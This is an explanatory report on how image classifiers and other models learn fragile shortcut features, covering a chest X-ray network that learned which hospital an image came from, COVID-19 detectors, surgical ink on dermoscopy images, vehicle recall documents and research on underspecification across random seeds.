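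In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original mixed images and found that people often disagreed about the texture. When CNNs could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they recognised the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21% on average, so the original percentages describe a minority of cases. Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture, and scored each network by how high it ranked the right class. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Adversarial training, which had seemed to make networks rely much more on shape, had no significant effect on the preference.

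These results rule out the strong claim that CNNs are bound to prefer texture, but the three tests measure different things, as the hospital classifier shows. If someone erased the marker from every scan, the classifier would use the body sign instead and keep 85% accuracy, or 89% of its original score. Testing it by removing one feature at a time would therefore suggest only a mild reliance on the marker. Testing it on each feature separately would show that it can use both. Only a test in which the two features conflict would show that the classifier always follows the marker, and they conflict in half of the second hospital's patients.

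## Which failures in real use have been traced to fragile features?

Tracing a failure to a feature requires changing only that feature and checking whether the network's output changes. Researchers have done this for several medical image classifiers, including one product approved for sale in Europe. For road vehicles, official documents from 2025 and 2026 describe many failures in detail, but none identifies a learned feature as the cause.

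The table grades the evidence by this test. A cause counts as shown by experiment if researchers varied the feature itself, in the images or in the training data. It counts as inferred if the feature was available to the network and the errors are consistent with the network using it. It is only suspected if a fragile feature could explain the failure but nobody has identified one.

| System | What changed | What went wrong | Proposed cause | Grade |
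|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector built for research | Patients from a third hospital | Lower accuracy than the test had suggested | The hospital each image came from | Shown by experiment |
| COVID-19 detectors rebuilt by researchers | Patients from other hospitals | Half the predictive performance lost | Markers beside the lungs, position of the shoulders | Shown by experiment for some images, inferred for the overall loss |
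| Approved skin-lesion classifier | Surgical ink on the skin | Many more harmless moles flagged | The ink | Shown by experiment, but inferred for how the network learned it |
| Tesla driver assistance | Glare, fog or dust | Crashes after a late warning or none | No feature identified | Only suspected |
| Waymo driverless cars, roadworks | Closed freeway lanes and ramps | Cars drove into construction zones | Wrong priorities, failed recognition or both | Only suspected |
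| Waymo driverless cars, school buses | A new software release | Cars moved off too early | Changed predictions of other road users | No fragile feature implicated |

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

The invented hospital classifier with its scanner marker has a close counterpart in chest X-ray research. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH and measured its AUC, which would be 1 if the network ranked every ill patient above every healthy one. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

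Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). As a result, in nearly three quarters of all pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A rule that ranks patients only by hospital gets all of those pairs right. When Zech and colleagues tested such a rule, its AUC was 0.861.

The network's advantage disappeared when the researchers tested it on one hospital at a time. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images, about the same as networks trained at each hospital alone. If a clinic had set the network to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it would have wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia on the pooled test, but 55% at Mount Sinai and 77% at both the NIH and Indiana. The pooled score was therefore misleading even for the hospitals that had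 supplied the training data.

The evidence so far is consistent with the network using the hospital as a cue, but doesn't prove it. To test the idea, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the pooled test | AUC in Indiana |
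|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict the disease, the network did as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the higher the pooled score climbed, but the Indiana score did not improve. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, and the experiment's best-supported finding is that this shortcut inflated the test score. The evidence that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The original pooled network did better there than the networks trained at one hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, although those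 differences could also be chance.

Zech and colleagues did not establish which part of the image revealed the hospital, and there may be no single part. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have removed the shortcut, however, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty.

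Restricting the data to one hospital would not have solved the problem either. Another network identified without error whether each of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

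### COVID-19 detectors and the markers beside the lungs

The pneumonia network was a research model, and Zech and colleagues only simulated its use for screening. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers built many detectors that they hoped to use in hospitals. The shortcut in their training data was often even stronger, because X-rays of infected patients came from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly in that data.

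*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this set-up. The COVID-positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images came from the NIH's collection of 112,120. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

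Heat maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's answer, highlighted the lungs in some images but also left–right markers, image corners and shoulders. Because a heat map alone is weak evidence, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's predicted odds of infection rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

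These edits show that markers and shoulder position can decide the answer for particular images, but not how much of the overall loss they explain. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested other explanations. Simpler networks lost as much performance as complex ones, which suggests that model complexity was not the cause. They also checked whether the Spanish images were harder to classify, since the Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory tests and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when they counted as positive only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Shortcuts are the best remaining explanation for most of the loss, but this is an inference.

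The classifiers did respond to some signs of the disease itself. DeGrave and colleagues also trained an image-generating network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones. It changed the markers and image borders, but it also changed the density of the lungs, as the disease does. The classifiers usually labeled the altered images positive.

Taking positive and negative images from the same region did not solve the problem either. DeGrave and colleagues trained other networks on images from one Spanish region, expecting fewer shortcuts, but these networks also did well on held-out images and badly on images from elsewhere. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods, so they could still differ systematically.

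DeGrave and colleagues had to rebuild the COVID-19 detectors they studied, because other teams had usually published instructions for building them but not the trained networks. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that the same instructions can produce a range of networks because training is partly random. The team therefore tested hundreds of variants. Their results apply to a common way of building detectors, not directly to any one published system.

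Probably few of these COVID-19 detectors ever reached patients. A systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for reading the scans, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason. The detectors are therefore better evidence that shortcut learning can keep systems out of the clinic than that it harms patients there.

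### Surgical ink on the skin

The case closest to real use involves a neural network, approved as a medical device in Europe, that estimates how likely a skin lesion is to be melanoma from a magnified photograph. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how gentian violet, the ink in surgical skin markers, affects the network's estimates. The researchers photographed 130 lesions before and after marking the skin, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

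| Photographs | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. Differences between patients cannot explain the increase, because the lesions were the same. The second round of photographs is also unlikely to have been worse in general, because the results were good after cropping. The cropped photographs even gave fewer false alarms than the original ink-free ones, so a lesion's surroundings, or its size in the frame, probably affected the network even without ink.

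Why the network responds to ink is less certain. The researchers suggest that ink appeared more often around melanomas than around harmless moles in its training set of more than 120,000 images, which would make ink a shortcut feature. But melanomas can also contain blue-black areas, and a network trained without inked images might respond to ink as it does to these areas. Researchers could test the two explanations by counting the inked images in the training set or by retraining the network without them.

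The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, a much smaller change than the rise in false alarms. This is because the AUC measures only how the network ranks patients, and ink raises the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas. A doctor using a fixed cut-off would have seen far more change than the AUC suggests.

### What the vehicle documents establish

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. It perceives the road through cameras alone, so Tesla added software designed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In March 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, upgraded its investigation of this software. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles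 and nine crashes, one fatal, and lists six more incidents for analysis.

In the crashes that investigators had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The system failed under distribution shift, for at least three possible reasons. The network might have relied on a fragile feature, such as fine detail that the glare disturbed while the vehicle was still visible in the camera image. The glare might instead have erased the vehicle from the image, in which case no feature could have helped. It is also possible that the system detected the poor image quality but its warning threshold was too high.

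NHTSA is investigating whether drivers get enough warning, and has not settled which explanation is right. Tesla's own analysis found that a later version of the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes, but this doesn't show which patterns FSD uses to recognise a car. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. Without those figures, outsiders have no test score from before the crashes to compare with performance on the road.

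Waymo operates driverless cars, and the recall reports it writes and files with NHTSA come closer to describing a perception failure. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

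Waymo attributes the May events to its cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The report's field for the cause is blank. The remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Even if the problem has gone away, nobody outside the company can tell which of these changes fixed it. A fragile feature could have made the cars miss the signs, but so could a shortage of similar signs in the training data.

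Two other Waymo recalls show how easily an outsider could blame the wrong part. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo traced this to a software release in August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new predictions triggered an existing function for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles at the wrong moment. A reader of the media reports that led NHTSA to open its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), might well have guessed that the cars could not recognise the stop arm.

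Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations from this behaviour and no collisions. The explanation comes from the company, but it is specific, and the timing supports it because the behaviour appeared only with the new release. The prediction software may contain fragile features, but nothing in the recall report suggests that one caused the error.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that met a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car correctly detected water that might be too deep to cross, but wrongly responded by slowing down and driving on.

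### Why the cause usually stays open

The ink study shows that researchers can sometimes trace a failure even when the model is closed. The team could photograph the same mole twice and compare the device's answers without knowing its parameters. They needed the training data only to explain why it reacted to ink. The same approach is much harder for a car because a crash happens once. Testing whether glare caused it would require running the original camera recording through the exact software version.

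Those records are often missing or held by the company. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a Tesla that drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged. The car's logs could show whether FSD was active, but investigators had not confirmed that it was, and the police had not released the software version. In the visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently. NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. In July, NHTSA requested the software version, alerts, vehicle data logs and any video for each crash in which FSD was active at any time from 15 seconds before the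 crash until its end.

Several conditions also tend to change at once. Mount Sinai differed from the other hospitals in its equipment, in how readily it labelled an image as pneumonia, and in its patients, many of whom were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues could separate the effect of the disease rate only because they could rebuild the training set. On the road, the driver is another variable. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* cites a count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. A crash involving a sleeping driver would have at least two causes, and a perfectly timed warning might not have prevented it.

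A company also doesn't always need to know the cause to reduce the danger. After the flood incident, Waymo kept its cars away from roads and weather conditions with a higher risk of flooding while it developed a final remedy. This was sensible, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the software. Researchers have more reason to look for the responsible feature, which helps explain why the best evidence comes from them and mostly concerns systems that were not in use.

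### Are these cases typical?

Published cases probably exaggerate how common these failures are, because a network that diagnoses lung disease from a metal token makes a more memorable paper than one that works as expected. The same studies also contain less striking results. Zech and colleagues made five main comparisons between familiar and outside images, and found a significant drop in performance in three of them. In the other two, the NIH network had an AUC of 0.750 on its own images and 0.725 on images from Indiana, and the Mount Sinai network had 0.802 and 0.756. The Indiana test included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so it could easily have missed a real drop, but it clearly rules out chance-level performance. Zech and colleagues also cite a large study of retinal photographs in which performance varied but stayed fairly high, with AUCs between 0.889 and 0.983 at outside hospitals.

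The COVID-19 detectors may be an extreme case because of how people assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* searched four collections of chest X-rays with networks that were each built to respond to one shortcut. If such a network can distinguish a collection's positive images from its negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The paper found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had curated.

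Careful curation therefore seems to help, though the method can detect only the shortcuts it tests for. One of the three clean collections came from BIMCV, the Spanish project that also supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive images. The two results are compatible because DeGrave and colleagues combined those images with negative ones from a different collection, and combining collections can create a shortcut.

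The documents are not enough to determine how common the vehicle failures are. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars could be many or few, depending on how far the cars drove on FSD in glare and fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage under FSD, but not for the share driven in poor visibility. The known cases can also leave out failures. Tesla's count may be too low, and at Mount Sinai even a shortcut as crude as reversed black and white went unnoticed until someone checked.

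A network may perform just as well at a new hospital and still rely on the wrong features. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the patient's sex from an X-ray, and the side from which the technician had taken the image, even at new hospitals. If infection rates differ between men and women in the same way at the training hospital and the new one, a COVID-19 detector could keep part of its score by using the patient's sex. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube could score well at every hospital that uses this treatment, yet miss the emergency patients who have not yet had a tube and most need the diagnosis.

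## Why can a test score not tell a dependable model from a fragile one?

Two models can have the same accuracy on an in-distribution test while relying on different features. The test then gives no reason to prefer either model, even if one would fail at a new hospital. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that tie on this test. These ties matter in practice if the models behave differently after deployment.

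### An epidemic forecast with too little data

Their simplest example involves no neural network. The SIR model of an epidemic divides N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. With a transmission rate β and an average infection of D days, the number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β · (I/N) · S − I/D

Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes

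dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal only this difference. The table shows three pairs of β and D for which early cases double every week, along with the peak the SIR model predicts for each pair in a population of one million.

| Length of infection (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth per day | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
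| 1 day | 1.10 | 0.10 | 4,300 |
| 5 days | 0.30 | 0.10 | 63,000 |
| 20 days | 0.15 | 0.10 | 300,000 |

D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from the SIR model itself, so the model was exactly right and gradient descent only had to recover two numbers. Gradient descent still found models that fitted the early data equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the starting value of D. Epidemiologists avoid this by using outside knowledge, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

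### Two routes to failure

At the invented hospital described earlier, the most accurate classifier has to use the scanner marker rather than the body sign. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because using the shortcut improves accuracy on the training data. They put the skin classifier's reaction to surgical ink in the same category.

Now suppose that the marker and the body sign both agreed with the diagnosis in all 10,000 patients. A classifier that used only the body sign and one that used only the marker would both score 100% at the first hospital. At the second hospital, where the marker is unrelated to the disease, the body-sign classifier would still score 100%, but the marker classifier would score 50%. Both fit the training data equally well, so which one training produces depends on details such as the random starting parameters.

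If the shortcut helps predict the labels in the data, every well-trained copy of the model should have the same defect, and removing that defect should lower accuracy on the ordinary test, as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. If good and bad models instead get the same test score, copies can differ in their defects, and a developer could require the better behaviour without losing accuracy.

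To detect ties, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. They checked that the copies scored about equally on the in-distribution test, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a behaviour that the ordinary test does not check. Large differences between copies on a stress test are evidence of underspecification, but small differences are not evidence against it, because training may break a tie the same way every time. For instance, if training always favours the simpler of two perfectly predictive features, the copies will all fail together.

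### Fifty copies of one image network

The main experiment used 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of photographs. All 30 started from the same pretrained parameters and differed only in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained network to a task. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

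| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Chance cannot explain this spread, because if the copies made independent mistakes on the 50,000 images, their scores would have a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points. Some copies must be systematically better than others at classifying pixelated images, although nobody intended them to differ.

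Among copies of the same design, accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies these were. For each type of corruption, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with ordinary accuracy included zero, as did the intervals for correlations between different corruptions. With 50 copies these intervals are wide, so a modest correlation could exist. On ObjectNet, the BiT copies with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Ordinary accuracy also separates the two designs, since BiT does better in every row of the table, but this doesn't establish how useful ordinary accuracy is for forecasting.

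Copies with equal scores can also make different mistakes. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on the labels of 16% of ordinary images on average and 51% of ObjectNet images, although their accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varied. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because both copies usually mislabel ObjectNet images and each image has many possible wrong labels.

One copy of a network can outscore another because it is better or because the particular test images happen to suit it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates these two effects and estimates that the true standard deviation in accuracy between runs is only about 0.03 points for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Someone who trains many copies and keeps the one with the best test score is therefore mostly selecting for luck. This finding limits any claim that random seeds matter for ordinary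 accuracy, but it also means that the copies are even closer in accuracy than their scores suggest. The study also found larger variation under distribution shift, which it left unexplained.

D'Amour and colleagues give a partial theoretical explanation by analysing a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at random values. As the network and dataset grow, two copies with different random weights reach the same in-distribution error while computing very different functions. A small shift of the inputs, chosen against one copy, can triple that copy's error and barely affect the other's. Nakkiran's adversarial bugs similarly fooled one network and no others.

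### Retinas, skin and hospital records

The medical experiments used models intended for real use, including one that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of this model on pictures from several types of camera and tested them on a type that was not in the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera type than on the standard test, even after accounting for the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712; p = 0.007). The researchers also compared calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the actual frequency of disease. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

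The evidence from skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of a classifier had similar overall accuracy but varied more within some skin types. Smaller groups give noisier scores, so D'Amour and colleagues compared the variation with what random groups of the same size would produce. Only skin type IV stood out, with p = 0.03. They tested four skin types, and even with no real differences, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time. They call the result exploratory, which seems right.

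A third medical model predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. It can use both physiological measurements and hospital routines, such as the time of day at which staff order blood tests. Its 15 copies differed in random seed and in the type of network unit. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed tests unrelated to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more among the copies. Two copies that differed only in their seed each changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary trial, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so the shortcut was not needed to reach that score.

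Linear models also have this problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many of the variants are near duplicates, and swapping one for another hardly changed accuracy for British participants but changed it much more for participants of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135.

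### How long an audit stays valid

A stress test result applies only to the copy of the model that was tested. Suppose a buyer requires 20% accuracy on pixelated images, and an auditor approves a ResNet-50 that scores 23%. The developer then retrains the network with a new seed and changes nothing else. If scores follow a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation in the table, the new copy has a 55% chance of missing the requirement. The developer would see almost no sign of this failure in the new copy's accuracy on ordinary images.

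If a developer retrains a model after an accident and the fault is gone, the repair may have fixed the cause, or the new copy may lack the fault by chance. Retraining several times with and without the repair would help show which. A shortcut that improves accuracy on the training data should reappear in most copies, so an audit that finds one is also informative about later versions.

Fairness audits have a similar problem. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites earlier work in which measures of fairness between groups varied substantially from one training run to the next. A company could therefore pass or fail an audit partly by chance, even if its data and method stayed the same.

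Two copies of a model can have almost the same accuracy and still give individual people different answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five random seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, yet two copies disagreed on about 5% of the questions. The paper emphasises a more dramatic figure that cannot be correct. It reports that two copies were both right on only 52% of examples in a task where accuracy was 90%, but two copies with that accuracy must both be right on at least 80%. The BoolQ numbers are consistent with each other, although they come from an in-distribution test of one model.

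Random variation between copies also makes it harder to say that one method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add it to the usual margin of error for comparing models A and B:

SE² = SE_AB² + δ_A² + δ_B²

The first term on the right comes from the limited number of test cases, and it is the only term that a larger test shrinks. δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between training runs. If both are one point, these two terms alone give a margin of 1.4 points, so A must lead by about 2.3 points before the chance that B is really as good falls below 5%. In simulations with realistic test sizes, Sanchez and colleagues found that the lead had to exceed 3 points.

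Sanchez and colleagues' one-point deviation comes from medical studies that tested models on 16 to 188 cases. On such small tests, much of the apparent variation between copies may be the kind of luck *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* describes, which would shrink on a larger test. They acknowledge that they may overestimate the problem for large tests, but expect that variation within patient groups could remain substantial.

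### When the copies share a pretrained model

Many developers now start from a large pretrained model and only fine-tune it. Whether this removes the problem depends on which stage of training determines how models with equal test scores differ. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. In a stress test, they measured whether a model rated, for example, a sentence about a doctor as closer to one about a man than to one about a woman. They then correlated this tendency with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models and had little relation to accuracy on the similarity task.

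Both stages of training affected the results, and copies from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other. In another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the copies' accuracy on the matched test set stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but their accuracy on most stress tests varied much more. Ordinary accuracy helped predict how well copies coped with spelling mistakes, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.43, but it was almost no help in predicting results on most other stress tests.

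A much larger experiment suggests that pretraining is the more important stage. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 models that differ only in their pretraining seeds. Among those with nearly the same pretraining loss, accuracy on the generalisation test after fine-tuning varied 7.2-fold. Models that never generalised performed as well in-distribution on the fine-tuning task as those that did. The paper also reports fine-tuning seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The fine-tuning seed made much difference only for borderline models, while the rest generalised consistently well or consistently badly. The experiment covers only one fine-tuning task, so the 7.2-fold variation may not be typical.

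On chest X-rays, the fine-tuning seed clearly makes little difference for some pretrained models. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning of four pretrained models with three new seeds. For two of the models, the AUC had a standard deviation of at most 0.001. The most sensitive model had a standard deviation of 0.014, and its average AUC over the new seeds was 0.579, compared with 0.616 in the original run. Three repeats are too few to measure the spread well.

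These findings are consistent with each other if pretraining determines most of a fine-tuned copy's behavior. A company that fine-tunes one purchased model several times may then see reassuringly similar results, because every copy inherits the chance effects of the same pretraining run. The company would have to repeat its stress tests when the supplier releases a newly pretrained version, even if its own fine-tuning procedure had not changed.

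### Training the alternatives on purpose

New seeds reveal a tie only if training sometimes breaks it differently. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, instead force several models to solve the same task in different ways. They use each model's input gradient, a list of how much the model's output would change with a small change to each number in the input. For every pair of models, training adds the penalty

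cos²( ∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x) )

where ∇f₁(x) and ∇f₂(x) are the two input gradients. The penalty is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so the models have to respond to different patterns.

An image has so many pixels that models can satisfy this requirement trivially. In the first trials, each model relied on a few isolated pixels, which Teney and colleagues compare to adversarial examples. So they added a second penalty for responding to changes that do not occur in natural images, using unlabelled examples to estimate which changes do occur.

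They tested the method on collages of four small pictures. During training, all four pictures predicted the label perfectly. In each test, only one picture still predicted the label, and the other three were random. The table compares a normally trained network with the best of eight models trained together, after further fine-tuning. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained on data in which only that picture predicted the label.

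| Informative picture | Ordinary training | Best of eight models | Trained for that picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House-number digit | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Item of clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way used only the handwritten digit, the simplest of the four, and training more of them did not change this. Comparing networks trained from different seeds would therefore have missed the other three solutions. The result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Teney and colleagues chose the best model for each test by its score on that test, and their unlabelled examples included the test images.

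Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images in which the test hospitals differ from the training hospitals. Researchers kept the inner layers of a trained network fixed and retrained only its final classifier. The ordinary classifier was 68.4% accurate at the test hospitals, while the best of 12 deliberately different ones reached 81.6%. The network had therefore already computed features that worked at the new hospitals, but its ordinary classifier used them poorly.

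Accuracy at the training hospitals did not show which of the 12 models to choose, and the best model for one set of new hospitals was usually not the best for another. But a small amount of labelled data from the hospitals where the model would be used was enough to choose one. Scores on 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 99.87% with scores on the full test.

Teney and colleagues suggest that the number of different models one can train this way might measure how underspecified a task is. Counting good models would not be enough, because a larger set of them does not necessarily bring more disagreement, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds in its study of the Rashomon set, the set of near-equally accurate models for a task. The choice of starting parameters often caused more of the disagreement than other sources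 of randomness. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proposes making use of the alternatives by switching to a different near-optimal model for inputs flagged as suspicious, but finds that more varied sets also leak more information.

Where labelled data from the new setting are unavailable, expert knowledge can help choose between models with equal test scores. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival after prostate cancer treatment with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Trained on 68,345 patients, the model had an AUC of 0.77, but it sometimes predicted higher survival for a more advanced tumour stage when all other features stayed the same. Guided by a survey of five clinicians, they required that predicted survival never rise with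 any of nine features, including age and tumour stage. The new model behaved as the clinicians expected and also had an AUC of 0.77.

In this case, the constrained model behaved better without scoring lower on the ordinary test, as one would expect if the original model had been chosen from several that scored equally well. As the training set grew to 8,000 patients, the difference between the two models' predictions shrank and then levelled off, but did not disappear. Vallon and colleagues did not test whether the constrained model would predict better for patients treated elsewhere or in later years.

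## Can performance after deployment be forecast?

No method can forecast a model's accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled inputs alone. Suppose two cues, A and B, always agreed with each other and with the label in the training data, and the trained model follows A. In the new setting, the cues conflict in half of the cases. If the label there follows A, the model is 100% accurate, and if it follows B, the model is 50% accurate. The inputs, the model's answers and its confidence in them are the same either way. A forecast therefore needs an assumption about how the new setting differs from the old one.

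Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a classifier's accuracy on a new distribution is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for it. Even someone who knew the training distribution and the distribution of new inputs exactly could calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only under assumptions that determine how likely each label is for each new input. Those probabilities would also be enough to build the best possible classifier for the new setting.

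Two reasonable assumptions can also give different forecasts. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones at a hospital where half the patients are ill. There, 60% of patients have the symptom, and a classifier that predicts illness whenever the symptom is present is 80% accurate. At a second hospital, 78% of patients have the symptom. If the symptom is still as common among the ill and among the healthy, then 80% of the second hospital's patients must be ill, and the classifier is 86% accurate. If instead the risk of illness is unchanged for patients with the symptom (75%) and for those without it (12.5%), the classifier is 78% accurate. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right under both assumptions.

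### Accuracy on the line

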